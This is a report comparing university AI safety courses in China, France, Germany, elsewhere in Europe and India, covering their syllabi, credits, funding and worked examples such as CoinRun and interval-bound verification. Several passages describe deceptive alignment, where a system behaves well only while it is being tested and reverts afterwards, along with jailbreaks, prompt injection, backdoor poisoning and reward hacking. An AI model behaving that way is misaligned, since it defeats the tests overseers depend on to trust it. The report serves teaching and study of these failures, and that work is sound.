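Ji and colleagues wanted their survey to be "comprehensive yet beginner-friendly", and they support it with a website of tutorials and other resources. The survey's main chapters cover learning from feedback, learning under changed conditions, assurance (checking whether a system is aligned) and governance. A lecturer could easily teach a term-long course in that order.

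The text would be difficult as a first textbook. Its contents list shows no exercises. The introduction mentions reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation, situational awareness and "mesa-optimization objectives" within a few lines, well before the text explains them, and the discussion of rewards assumes some knowledge of reinforcement learning. The February 2024 revision also predates much of the current evidence on how advanced models behave. The text would work better as background reading for graduate students with a teacher to guide them.

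The Chinese version is 21 pages long and refers readers to the English survey for details, but it explains RLHF step by step. Its section on releasing models openly would suit a class debate. Supporters say that openness lets more people find faults and prevents a few companies from holding all the power. Critics reply that anyone can retrain an open model to do harm, and that attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones. Neither of Zhu's pages indicates whether the Peking course uses either version.

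### Deception and loss of control

The survey treats deception and loss of control as central problems. Ji and colleagues describe systems that might seek power, manipulate people or avoid being shut down, and they discuss human extinction. They cite a poll in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly in the long run, but caution that the wording of the question may affect such results.

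The Chinese version states this just as strongly. Its abstract quotes the 2023 statement by AI scientists and public figures that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its list of dangerous behaviours begins with deceptive alignment. One example is an experiment in which simulated organisms evolved to reproduce more slowly when they were being tested.

Safe RLHF is also vulnerable to deception. The cost model scores the answers a system gives in training, so it can't distinguish a harmless system from one that behaves harmlessly only while people are checking. A stricter limit wouldn't help, because both systems would meet it. Ji and colleagues therefore want tools for looking inside a model as well as tests of its behaviour.

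The teaching that can be confirmed gives these problems much less space. BIMSA's outline mentions neither deception nor loss of control. The closest topics are in the last line of the alignment lecture, which covers interpretability and how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for them to check. Students at Peking may well be taught more about these problems, since Yang is the survey's corresponding author, but the one-line course description isn't enough to confirm this.

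## The AI safety course at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay

Loss of control seems to be a larger part of "Turing Seminar – An introduction to AGI Safety", a course taught in France at two highly selective institutions, ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. People from outside the permanent faculty created and taught the seminar. Nearly all the public information about it comes from them, including the statement that it carries credit.

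### From a non-profit to a master's course

The seminar began with EffiSciences, a non-profit that started in January 2022 and works on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. By mid-2023 it had about 20 volunteers and four employees, according to Dana, Ségerie and Berthet in *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*. They suggest that groups elsewhere with a capable teacher could try sending universities a couple of emails.

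In its first year, the seminar had 40 students in three classes, one at ENS Ulm, one at ENS Paris-Saclay and one in the MVA, a master's programme in mathematics, computer vision and machine learning that supplies many of France's AI researchers. Dana and colleagues count these as three universities, but the MVA is a programme of ENS Paris-Saclay, so later accounts name only two institutions.

The main teacher was Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had been a teaching assistant at intensive AI safety programmes in Berkeley and London. Segerie also gave a one-day series of lectures at ENS Ulm, and the lectures are available on YouTube.

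In 2024 EffiSciences set up the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which took over the teaching, and Segerie became its executive director. CeSIA dates its founding to March, but to May in its funding appeal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. Its part-time scientific director, Vincent Corruble, was an associate professor at Sorbonne University.

### What the course covers

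The first version had ten two-hour sessions and about a thousand slides. Segerie began with what the best AI systems could do, then covered how they might cause serious harm, and ended with interpretability, first for image models and then for transformers. Dana and colleagues recommend stopping for ten-minute discussions in some sessions and setting exercises after each part of a lesson.

Much of the material came from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online reading course. Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, lists its weekly topics from about the same time:

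1. Artificial general intelligence.
2. Reward misspecification, which means rewarding the wrong thing, and instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals might all seek power or resources because these help with almost any goal.
3. Goal misgeneralisation.
4. Splitting up tasks so that people can supervise work too difficult for them to check whole.
5. Adversarial techniques for the same purpose, such as having two AI systems argue against each other.
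6. Interpretability.
7. Agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason) and governance.

The seminar adapted this list and added material on interpretability, so its own order probably differed in places.

The latest edition listed on CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* page had seven two-hour sessions and a project, which cut class time from 20 hours to 14. It used the AI Safety Atlas, CeSIA's open textbook, which starts with capabilities and risks, then covers governance, and then technical topics such as interpretability and oversight. The book had nine chapters in early 2025, too many for each to have its own session. By then the two institutions were teaching about 100 students a year from it, according to the Atlas team's appeal on Manifund.

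The seven-session edition probably took place in the academic year 2024–25. CeSIA's list gives no dates, but it seems to be ordered from newest to oldest, and this edition appears above a programme from summer 2024. The list marks the edition as completed, and a search found no later one, though the course may have continued without anyone updating the page.

The organisers' accounts don't give prerequisites, the number of credits or a marking scheme. CeSIA's page describes a certificate, separate from a university mark, for courses that use the Atlas. To earn it, participants commonly have to attend 80% of sessions, read the textbook, join in discussions and submit a project, though the requirements vary between courses.

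### A session on goal misgeneralisation

Students at ENS very probably studied goal misgeneralisation, because it had its own week in AGI Safety Fundamentals and the Atlas also covers it. The video game CoinRun, which appears in the Peking survey, is a good example, though the ENS slides may use another.

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The levels are randomly generated, so a program can't succeed by memorising one route. It receives a reward only for touching the coin. After enough training, it reliably reaches the coin, even in levels it has never seen, and its developers might reasonably conclude that it has learned to fetch coins.

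But it may have learned to go right. Both goals produce the same behaviour as long as the coin is always at the right-hand end. Suppose that the coin is worth 10 points and that, when researchers move it somewhere else, a program that simply runs right still bumps into it in 40% of levels. The average scores would be:

| Position of the coin | Program that seeks the coin | Program that runs right |
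|---|---|---|
| Always at the end | 10 | 10 |
| Moved in 5% of levels | 10 | 9.7 |
| Moved in every level | 10 | 4 |

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. When the coin is always at the end of the level, a program that seeks the coin and one that simply runs right earn the same reward, so training favours neither. The program may then learn whichever goal is easier, and running right doesn't require it to recognise a coin. This explains why the real program often ran to the end of the level after researchers moved the coin.

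The program still avoided obstacles and enemies on the way. It kept its skill in the new levels but used it for the wrong purpose, which can be worse than incompetence. A delivery robot that can't find its way in a new city will probably get stuck, while one that navigates well towards the wrong goal can keep causing trouble. The failure is also easy to miss, because a tester who counted how many levels the program finished would give it full marks.

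The problem differs from reward misspecification because the reward in CoinRun was correct. The program never received a reward for reaching the end without the coin. When RLHF rewards a pleasing answer over a correct one, developers can try to fix the reward, but in CoinRun they have to change the training levels. Moving the coin in 5% of them gives the coin-seeking program an advantage of 0.3 points, so training can now favour it.

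Developers can do this only if they notice the coincidence. Suppose the coin is also the only yellow object in the game. A program that learned to seek yellow things would score 10 in every row of the table, and nobody would discover the mistake until a level contained a yellow flower.

The Atlas chapter on generalisation also covers deceptive alignment, in which a system has a different goal from the one it is being trained for but behaves well because it recognises that it is in training. The CoinRun program couldn't recognise this, so moving the coin exposed its goal immediately. A more capable system might recognise the altered levels as a test, fetch the coin in them, and later go back to running to the right. As with Safe RLHF, behavioural tests can't rule this out, which is one reason to teach interpretability in the same course.

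In early 2025 the Atlas team said that this chapter relied mainly on a few papers from Google DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. The team wanted to add more experiments and more machine-learning research from outside the AI safety field on why systems trained in different ways learn different things.

### What credit changes

Credit gives students a reason to keep attending when they are busy. EffiSciences also tried four self-study groups of five people without credit, but they did not work well. The remote groups soon stopped meeting, and some participants gave up for lack of time and motivation. The lack of credit probably wasn't the only cause, since Dana and colleagues also blame the absence of set reading and regular mentoring.

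The ENS safety course, with seven sessions and a project, could plausibly earn students about 3 ECTS credits, though the actual figure may differ. This estimate is based on a nuclear policy seminar at CIENS, a centre at ENS Ulm that studies conflict between states. That seminar has six two-hour sessions and earns 3 ECTS credits, which represent 75 to 90 hours of work, only 12 of them in class. All CIENS courses count towards the ENS diploma, according to the page for its *Seminar on misinformation in the age of Artificial Intelligence*.

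For the teachers, the main benefit of offering the seminar for credit was credibility. Dana and colleagues say it strengthened their relationship with the universities and showed that some safety topics were scientifically mature enough to teach. They also reached students through other professors' courses, an approach that needs a willing professor but no new course. They helped to set a final exam on AI safety for one course, and a two-month hackathon at the Collège de France, about systems that encounter unfamiliar data, was part of an assignment in another. Segerie assessed students' safety projects in the MVA's separate course on responsible machine learning.

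The organisers were less pleased with the seminar as a way to recruit people. Only five of the first 40 students were looking to develop their skills further in the field, although two planned to teach the course the following year. By comparison, 16 of the 36 participants in EffiSciences' ten-day bootcamps became "highly involved". Dana and colleagues partly blame a shortage of safety internships in France.

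This comparison puts the seminar at a disadvantage, because people who apply to spend ten days on AI safety in a country lodge are already interested, whereas a credit course also attracts students who need an option that fits their timetable. The organisers judged each activity by how much extra time people would spend working on AI safety because of it. By that measure, a student who understood goal misgeneralisation and then went to work on medical scans would add nothing. But a university would consider that student a success, and so should anyone who wants ordinary AI developers to understand these failures, especially as Dana and colleagues expect many MVA students to become leading AI researchers.

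### Speed, and what it depends on

EffiSciences was teaching in elite institutions within about a year and a half of its founding, without waiting for a university to create a permanent post. Its teachers also worked in the field. An online textbook is easier to revise than a printed one, but the Atlas team admitted that it was struggling to keep up with new research. Readers gave the older chapters an average of 3.7 out of 5, against 4.2 for the newer ones.

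The team had one full-time member. Segerie wrote the original slides and later ran a new organisation while teaching. Jeanne Salle taught at ENS Ulm, so the course did not depend on a single lecturer, but a few departures could still have ended it. The first-year students who planned to teach were therefore a valuable result, even though there were few of them.

Funding was another weakness. At the time of its 2024 appeal, CeSIA had raised $150,000 of its $338,000 budget for 12 months. The main funders it lists include a Swedish foundation, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the last two of which give to AI safety work, but no French university. The Atlas team's smallest request, €47,000, would have funded its one full-time post for six months. A professor on a permanent contract can keep teaching the same course even if a donor withdraws.

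Below CeSIA's appeal, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked whether such a small organisation was trying to do too much by combining advocacy, research and teaching. Florent Berthet, its head of operations, conceded that it might have to narrow its work, but said that training was worth keeping because the team had two years' experience of running it and it brought in volunteers. His reply is reassuring about CeSIA's intentions, but it also means that the teaching partly serves CeSIA's own needs. By 2026 *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, an issue of CeSIA's newsletter, described the centre as an independent think tank, with training still among its activities.

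CeSIA lobbies on AI policy, so someone might also object to campaigners teaching a credit course, though permanent professors have political views too. The objection is stronger for the sessions on threats and governance, where the choice of readings can settle much of the argument in advance, than for the CoinRun exercises, which would be the same whoever set them. A co-teacher who disagreed with CeSIA about the risks would help.

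### Was it France's first?

CeSIA's announcement calls the ENS and MVA courses "the only and first accredited AI Safety courses in France", and a footnote raises the question of whether this is true of the whole European Union. The announcement later limits the claim to the safety of "general-purpose AI systems", meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Segerie's *Short Bio* makes a still weaker claim, describing "one of the only" accredited courses on AGI safety in the EU. But a notice from the discussion group AI-Phi for a talk by Segerie calls it the EU's first on general-purpose AI.

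The broad claim is wrong if AI safety includes protection against attack, as it does in this report. In *A.I. seminar*, Bernhard describes teaching second-year master's students at Université Côte d'Azur about data poisoning, membership inference and adversarial examples in the winter of 2022–23. That was around the time of the first Turing Seminar and about two years before CeSIA made its claim.

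In 2024–25, the engineering school CentraleSupélec offered a course in French called *Sécurité de l'IA* on its Rennes campus, with 15 hours of class time. Most of it was about attacks on neural networks and the use of AI in cybersecurity. CeSIA's French name, "Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA", contains the same phrase. CeSIA uses *sécurité* to mean safety, as French aviation does, while the Rennes course uses it to mean protection against attackers, so two courses on "la sécurité de l'IA" could have very little in common.

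The catalogue entry for Université Paris Dauphine's *Topics in trustworthy machine learning* in 2023–24 confirms 4 ECTS credits and 24 hours of lectures in English under Olivier Cappé. It is weaker evidence against CeSIA's claim, because "trustworthy" can mean many things.

Other French teaching is closer to responsible AI. A master's course at ENSTA Paris, another engineering school, covers bias, European law and "meaningful human control". Its cases include autonomous weapons and facial recognition. A multiple-choice test and a final paper each count for half the mark. École Polytechnique's *Trust and Responsible AI* is a programme taught by the institution's staff and colleagues. It includes Solenne Gaucher's course on fairness, Marianne Clausel's on explainable AI and Eric Goubault's on verifying neural networks, which means proving mathematically that a network will behave within set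 limits.

These courses cover attacks, fairness, law or mathematical guarantees, and none has a title or description that centres on general-purpose systems escaping human control. CeSIA can therefore reasonably make the narrower claim that its course was France's first on that subject, unless an earlier one comes to light. It was not the country's only AI safety course, even when CeSIA first said it was.

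## Courses in Germany and other continental European countries

The universities of Tübingen, Saarland, Freiburg and Aachen each teach a course with "AI Safety" or "Safety in AI" in its English title. The English avoids the ambiguity of *Sicherheit*, which can mean either safety or security, but the courses have little in common. One is about language models and agents, another is mostly about attacks and hateful content, a third covers society as much as technology, and the fourth includes mathematical proofs about neural networks.

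### Four German courses

Tübingen's course is the only one of the four with regular lectures and exercises. Geiping's *AI Safety* announced it for master's students on Mondays from April to July 2026, taught by Jonas Geiping, Sahar Abdelnabi and Maksym Andriushchenko. The University of Tübingen's module entry, also titled *AI Safety*, lists 6 ECTS credits and 60 hours of class time. Students complete a project and sit a closed-book exam.

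The Tübingen course covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, adversarial examples and hallucinations, and then alignment. One alignment topic is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Another is AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if its goals are wrong. The entry also lists watermarking (hiding a statistical signal in a model's output so people can identify it later), copyright, and methods for predicting what future systems will be able to do. Of the four courses, this one comes closest to the ENS seminar's concern with loss of control.

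Yang Zhang runs the Saarland seminar with CISPA, a research centre for information security in Saarbrücken. According to CISPA's *AI Safety*, the seminar covers value alignment, robustness and the governance of powerful AI systems. *Presentation Schedule* (Yang, 2025), a set of notices from a teaching assistant, offered students 32 papers, but only eight were about alignment and none had governance in its title. Of the 14 talks scheduled for November and December 2025, six were about jailbreaks and other attacks through prompts, four about hateful or unsafe content, two about privacy and two about alignment. Students ranked their three favourite papers, so the schedule partly reflects their tastes. The public pages list neither the credits nor a marking scheme.

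Freiburg's seminar goes furthest beyond computer science. Joschka Boedecker and Shengchao Yan organised it in the winter of 2025/26 around a textbook by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, according to the University of Freiburg's page for *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. After two introductory lectures, students presented and discussed the book's eight chapters, one per session. The chapters run from catastrophic risks to governance and include safety engineering, machine ethics and collective action problems. A collective action problem arises when, for example, every company would prefer to test its models for longer but none wants to fall behind the others, and better training methods wouldn't solve it. More students wanted to join than the room could hold, and Boedecker invited applicants to explain by email why a place mattered to them. The seminar's page doesn't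 list credits or assessment.

At RWTH Aachen, Holger Hoos, Marie Anastacio and Anna Münz teach a block seminar, with meetings close together near the end of the semester. It takes up to 20 master's or senior bachelor's students, according to the university's *Safety in AI Seminar, Winter Term 2025/2026*. Students work in pairs on robustness and verification, explanation, bias or privacy. Each pair starts from one recent paper, finds the rest of the literature itself, and presents the results in a talk and a report.

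The marking scheme is public only for an older edition. *Safety in AI* (Hoos, Anastacio and Bossek, 2022) gave 60% of the mark for a report of up to 20 pages, 30% for the talk and 10% for contributing to discussions of other pairs' work. That year the seminar had 11 pairs, slightly more than the official limit. Four studied ways of explaining a model's output, three studied robustness and verification, two studied privacy and two studied bias. None studied large language models. The seminar's general description has hardly changed since, though the assigned papers probably have.

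Students at each university would study a different problem with the delivery robot that pushes past pedestrians. Students in Tübingen might discuss how people could supervise the robot and limit what it can do. A Saarland student might try to take it over with a hidden instruction. Students in Freiburg could discuss why a company released it so early, and a pair of students in Aachen might try to prove that slight changes to the camera image would never make it fail to detect a pedestrian.

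### Proving that an answer won't change

At Aachen, verification means proving that no input within a given range changes a network's answer. Failed attacks can't prove this, because even after a thousand of them, the next attack on the same image may still succeed. A proof rules this out for every altered image in the range.

Consider an invented network that looks at two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and decides whether they belong to an 8 or a 6. It first calculates two intermediate values and then a score:

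h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3

The network classifies an image as an 8 if the score is positive and as a 6 if it is negative. The max function replaces negative numbers with 0, as many units in real networks do. For an image with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0.2, so the score is 0.5 and the network classifies the image as an 8.

If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, the simplest way to verify the answer is to work out the lowest and highest values each quantity could take, layer by layer. These are called interval bounds. For instance, the lowest possible score combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂.

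| Quantity | Original image | Range when ε = 0.1 | Range when ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| h₁ | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| h₂ | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 1 |

When ε is 0.1, the score can't fall below 0.1. That proves that the network answers 8 for every image in the range.

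When ε is 0.15, the lower bound is −0.1, so the proof fails even though no attack exists. The bound combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.45, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.75, and a pixel can't have both values at once. The lowest score that any image in this range can produce is 0.2.

Splitting the range of x₁ in half makes the proof work. If x₁ is between 0.45 and 0.6, h₁ is at least 0.7 and h₂ is at most 0.35, so the score is at least 0.05. If x₁ is between 0.6 and 0.75, h₁ is at least 0.85 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so the score is again at least 0.05. Every image in the range is in one of the two halves, so the network always outputs 8. Splitting requires a second calculation, and a large network may need an enormous number of splits. When ε is 0.3, no proof is possible, because lowering x₂ to 0.1 gives a score of −0.1 and the network outputs 6.

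In 2022 Hoos and colleagues gave one pair of students a paper on mixed-integer programming, an exact verification method. It treats each unit in the network as either on (passing its value forward) or off (giving 0), and searches for a combination that changes the network's answer. Two units have at most four combinations, but 100 units can have about 10³⁰, so the method depends on ruling out most of them without checking each one. Another pair studied "heuristic verification", starting from a paper that measures a network's robustness by attacking it. This approach is faster but doesn't prove that the network is robust.

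A proof covers only the conditions that someone wrote into it. If the original image was really a 6, the calculation above would prove that the network is consistently wrong. It also would not cover a sticker that turns one pixel completely black, since that change is much larger than 0.15.

### Testing a language model

No comparable proof exists that a large language model will refuse to help someone make a nerve agent. Verification needs a range of inputs and a condition that a program can check. Pixel brightness has a natural range, such as every value between 0.5 and 0.7. But someone can ask for a nerve agent in Czech, in code, as a scene in a novel or bit by bit over ten messages, and nobody knows how to write down all the possibilities. The condition is just as hard to define, because whether an answer is harmful depends on what it means and how someone could use it.

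Developers test models on examples. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 randomly chosen requests and gets no harmful answers. The tester can then be 95% confident that the true failure rate for requests of that kind is below about 0.3%. A model that receives a million such requests could still give up to 3,000 harmful answers. And this limit doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose their requests at random.

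A second Saarland seminar, *LLM safety (UdS, Winter 25-26)* (Du, 2025), ends with a session on each of the two main kinds of test. Du first assigns a paper on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test examples. The next paper is on red-teaming, in which testers search for whatever makes a model misbehave, here with a language model doing the searching. A benchmark allows a fair comparison between models, though a developer may have trained on its questions. Red-teaming can find failures that no benchmark contains, but it can't show that no failures remain.

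Yupei Du's seminar spends more of its time on alignment than the seminar called "AI Safety" does. It has sessions on RLHF, reward hacking, and how later training can undo a model's safety training, and the suggested readings include *Safe RLHF* from Peking University. Students present a paper for 45 to 60 minutes and then lead a discussion. In every session, Du gives each audience member 0, 1 or 2 points for participation. For 4 credits, the presentation counts for 60% of the mark and participation for 40%. For 7 credits, students also write a term paper of up to ten pages, which can be a survey or a small experiment and counts for half the mark.

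### When the chip is wrong

Proofs and tests usually depend on the computer calculating correctly. Engineers who build cars, trains and medical devices can't rely on this, because radiation or a worn component can flip a binary digit in a chip. Computers often store a neural network weight of 0.5 as 32 binary digits. Flipping the last digit changes the weight by less than a ten-millionth, but flipping the second changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which probably makes the network's answer useless.

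Politecnico di Torino's *Artificial Intelligence Safety (RESCHIP4EU)* is a free online module, in English, about faults in the hardware that runs neural networks. It takes up to 16 hours. Students first learn how neural networks run on different kinds of chip, and what the EU AI Act and industry standards require. They then study fault injection, causing faults on purpose and recording how often the network's answer changes. Engineers can do this in software, in a simulation of the chip's design or on the chip itself. The last part covers ways to detect faults or limit the damage, such as running the same calculation twice and comparing the results, or regularly processing a test input whose correct answer is known.

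The Torino module treats safety much as an aircraft engineer would, focusing on how hardware failures can make a sound AI system unsafe, even without an attacker or a badly chosen goal. The other European courses described here cover such failures little or not at all. The module comes from an EU-funded project on chip design and appears on an EU training site, which lists a diploma supplement as the credential but lists no ECTS credits. It is better evidence of what Torino's engineers mean by "AI safety" than of what its degree students have to take.

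### Proofs in Zurich, Graz, Brno and Leiden

Several universities near Germany teach verification in more depth than a single seminar topic allows. At ETH Zurich, a course formerly called "Reliable and Interpretable Artificial Intelligence" devoted four of its 13 lectures to verification in autumn 2025. Students began with interval bounds, called "Box" in the course, and mixed-integer programming. They then studied DeepPoly, which tracks how a network's values depend on one another and so rules out some of the impossible combinations of values that make interval bounds too loose. They also studied how to train networks that are easier to verify.

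Another four lectures in Zurich covered attacks, privacy, watermarks and evaluation for language models. The course therefore teaches students to use proofs where possible and tests otherwise. Students get weekly exercise sheets, build a system in a group coding project and take an exam in the style of the exercises.

Graz University of Technology, in Austria, also teaches proofs for reinforcement learning. Its course *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (SS 2026)*, taught by Bettina Könighofer, covers "shielding", in which a program called a shield checks each action against a model of the surroundings and blocks any that could break a safety rule. A shield could stop the delivery robot from driving into a pedestrian even though the robot's reward still favours speed. The shield depends on its model, however, and would fail if the model left out pedestrians who step off the kerb. In the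 second half of the term, students present topics of their own in small groups. The presentations count for 60 of the 100 points, and two earlier discussions of their research count for the other 40.

Jan Křetínský teaches *IA176 Safe and Explainable AI* at Masaryk University in Brno, Czech Republic, a 4-credit course in its autumn 2025 version. It covers verification, including interval-style methods, shields and mathematical guarantees for AI-controlled machines. It also covers badly chosen goals, including reward hacking and the "King Midas problem", named after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Another topic is the "gorilla problem", the concern that people might one day depend on the decisions of a more intelligent AI, as gorillas now depend on the decisions of humans. Students do homework and sit a closed-book exam.

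Leiden University, in the Netherlands, teaches almost the same seminar as Aachen, called *Seminar Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Its 2025/26 course description follows Aachen's nearly word for word but replaces "safety" with "trustworthiness". Students again work in pairs, and one aim is to apply formal verification to new problems. The seminar carries 6 credits, with 80% of the mark for a report and 20% for presenting it. Leiden's 2026/27 catalogue also lists a course called *Formal Methods for AI*.

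Courses with "trustworthy" in the title don't always have this mixture. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *Trustworthy AI*, a lecture course that began in April 2026, covers security, robustness, privacy and safety, with an emphasis on threats to deep learning. It would be a better fit for a student who liked the Zhejiang unit than for one who wanted to study fairness.

### Prague, the Nordic countries and Spain

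In Prague, some of the teaching comes from the social sciences. *Artificial Intelligence and Security*, a Charles University course open to students on a joint AI minor in winter 2025/26, relates machine learning to the main topics of security studies, the academic field concerned with war and threats to states. It also covers alignment, bias and adversarial attacks. The Czech title uses *bezpečnost*, which, like the German *Sicherheit*, can mean either safety or security, and here it seems to include international security as well. The same faculty's *Spojení člověk – umělá inteligence*, roughly "The Human–AI Nexus", is about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. It examines the possible benefits of aligned systems, the risks of unaligned ones, and whether the result would be an "End of History".

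*AI and Society*, a 6-credit master's course at the Czech Technical University in Prague, covers 12 topics, including open and closed development, fairness, regulation, the misuse of generative models and the philosophical origins of the debate about existential risk. One session connects alignment with social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. This problem arises in RLHF whenever the people comparing answers disagree. If 60% of them prefer blunt medical advice and 40% prefer gentle advice, a model trained on the majority view may give everyone blunt advice.

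There is less evidence from the Nordic countries. The *Course syllabus* from Chalmers, a Swedish technical university, describes lectures with four compulsory quizzes, two programming assignments and a project on AI and security. A research group at the University of Southern Denmark holds a regular reading group on alignment and interpretability, according to the AI Safety & Interpretability Lab's *AI Safety Readings*. The reading group is open to everyone but isn't a credit course.

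The example from Spain is also outside the degree system. Lukas, in *Talks*, lists a workshop on alignment, oversight and deception at a 2026 summer school run by the research institute ADIA Lab with the University of Granada. The listing doesn't show that any Spanish university offers a degree course in AI safety, but such courses may exist and be less visible from abroad.

### Starting a course quickly, and losing it

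Seminars and electives are the easiest way for a professor to introduce a new subject. German degree programmes commonly require students to take a seminar without specifying its topic, so a teacher can choose a new one without changing the degree's rules. At Saarland University, teachers propose seminars each semester and the computer science department assigns students to them. *Seminar Assignment Winter 2026/2027* includes Zhang's "AI Safety" again.

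Florian Mai taught two AI safety courses at Bonn within a year of becoming the leader of a junior research group there. Mai took up the post on 1 January 2025, according to Mai's *News and Updates*, and that summer taught "A(G)I Ethics", a 4-credit seminar on alignment, control, systemic risks and policy. The following winter Mai added "AI Alignment", worth 9 credits, according to the teaching page of Mai's alignment lab. Students in that course first discuss weekly readings, then carry out a technical project and write a six-page report.

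Tübingen also seems to have set up its course quickly. Geiping's teaching page still has the placeholder "ML-4xxx" instead of a course number, and one version of the university's entry has "INFO-4xxx". The version with a course number lists the course's frequency as "irregular" and gives no future date. The university may offer it again, but students who missed it in 2026 can't count on that.

A course that starts this easily can also end easily. If the teacher of an elective leaves, the university doesn't have to find a replacement, as it would for a compulsory course, because students can earn the same credits in a seminar on another topic. A successor will usually prefer to teach their own research. The risk is greatest when the teacher is a junior group leader, since such posts are usually temporary. None of the courses described here is known to have ended this way, and some are better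 protected than others. Tübingen's course has three teachers, and its official entry allows the lecturers to change. Masaryk offers its course every year to students from 39 fields of study.

Hoos's career suggests that a course can also continue after its teacher changes universities. Hoos was at Leiden when Aachen nominated him for a Humboldt Professorship, a German award meant to attract researchers from abroad, according to the Humboldt Foundation. He notes on his website that he started his Aachen group in January 2022 and kept a post in Leiden. An earlier entry from Leiden University describes its seminar as a collaboration with the one in Aachen. It isn't clear which university taught the material first, but both still teach it. Leiden's version has its own lecturer, Jan van Rijn, so it could continue if Hoos gave up his post there.

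## India's national online course on responsible and safe AI

"Responsible & Safe AI Systems", an online course on India's NPTEL programme, ran from July to October 2024. It enrolled 11,880 learners, and 5,114 people registered for its exam. By comparison, the two ENS institutions in France teach about 100 students a year. Because the course was online, it wasn't limited by room size, unlike in Freiburg, where more students wanted to study AI safety than the room could hold.

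Ponnurangam Kumaraguru of the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad teaches the course with Balaraman Ravindran and Arun Rajkumar of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. It grew out of a campus course in Hyderabad. In *Responsible & Safe AI Systems*, Kumaraguru, Ravindran and Rajkumar (2024) invite anyone interested in AI to join, and say that some knowledge of machine learning helps but isn't necessary. Kumaraguru's doctoral research was on protecting people from phishing. Ravindran studies reinforcement learning, heads IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI, and has worked on national AI policy. Rajkumar's doctorate was on ranking things from pairwise comparisons, the mathematical problem behind reinforcement learning from human feedback.

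### How NPTEL works

The Indian Institutes of Technology and the Indian Institute of Science run NPTEL, and IIT Madras coordinates it. Enrolment and lectures are free. Learners who want a certificate must do assignments, pay 1,000 rupees (about US$12) and sit a supervised exam at a test centre. NPTEL was still charging the same fee for a digital ethics course in April 2026.

The 2024 course had 12 assignments. A learner's best eight counted for 25% of the final score and the exam for 75%. Learners needed at least 40% on each part to earn a certificate, so someone who averaged 90% on the assignments but got 38% in the exam would not receive one, despite a total of 51%. The separate minimum makes sense because nobody supervises the assignments and a chatbot could do many of them.

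Each college decides whether to accept the certificate for credit. The 2024 course page gives the course three credit points, and a learner's certificate from the next run, NPTEL's *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* (2025), recommends three or four. SIT's *Scheme and Syllabus VII to VIII Sem AIML* (2026), from an Indian engineering college, lists the course as an online professional elective for students of AI and machine learning. CBIT's *Additional Minor Engineering Courses 2024 25 July December* (2024), a tentative list from an engineering college in Hyderabad, includes it in an additional minor in information security, along with courses on secure computation and practical cyber security.

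Students who want credit usually enrol through their college's "local chapter", its official link with NPTEL. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham's *SWAYAM-NPTEL Enrollments are Open* (2026) tells its students to use their university email address, and warns that NPTEL requires the same address for assignments and exam registration. A notice from another college, SRSVM Kamarpukur (2026), says that NPTEL now also checks a student's name, date of birth and gender against the database behind APAAR, India's academic identity number. If the details don't match, the student may have trouble transferring the credit.

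Students at SIT can take the course for credit, while others can watch the lecture videos for free.

### The twelve weeks

Weeks 1 and 2 start with the progress of AI over the previous five to ten years and a recap of deep learning. The teachers then divide the risks into "imminent" and "long-term". The imminent risks include toxic output, bias, badly specified goals and adversarial examples. The long-term ones are misuse, goal misgeneralisation and "Rogue AGI". This division was doubtful even in 2024, because two of the long-term risks had already occurred. Zhejiang's security unit opens with a case of misuse, an AI-assisted fraud from 2023, and goal misgeneralisation had appeared in a simple program that played the video game CoinRun.

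The same two weeks introduce the principles of responsible AI, such as transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness, and cover attacks on image models, language models and Go programs. The Go attacks show how narrow a program's skill can be. Researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human player, by getting it to build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. A strong amateur later learned the method and won without a computer's help.

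**Weeks 3 and 4** cover poisoning attacks that install backdoors, and then methods for examining and altering a model's internals. In probing, researchers train a small classifier on a model's internal values to test, for example, whether those values differ between true and false statements. In representation engineering, they look for a pattern in those values that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken it. Model editing changes a particular fact or behaviour without retraining the whole model.

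The teachers also include critiques of transparency as a route to safety. A common criticism of probing is that it can show that a model contains some information but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might detect that a loan program contains information about an applicant's religion even if religion has no effect on the decision.

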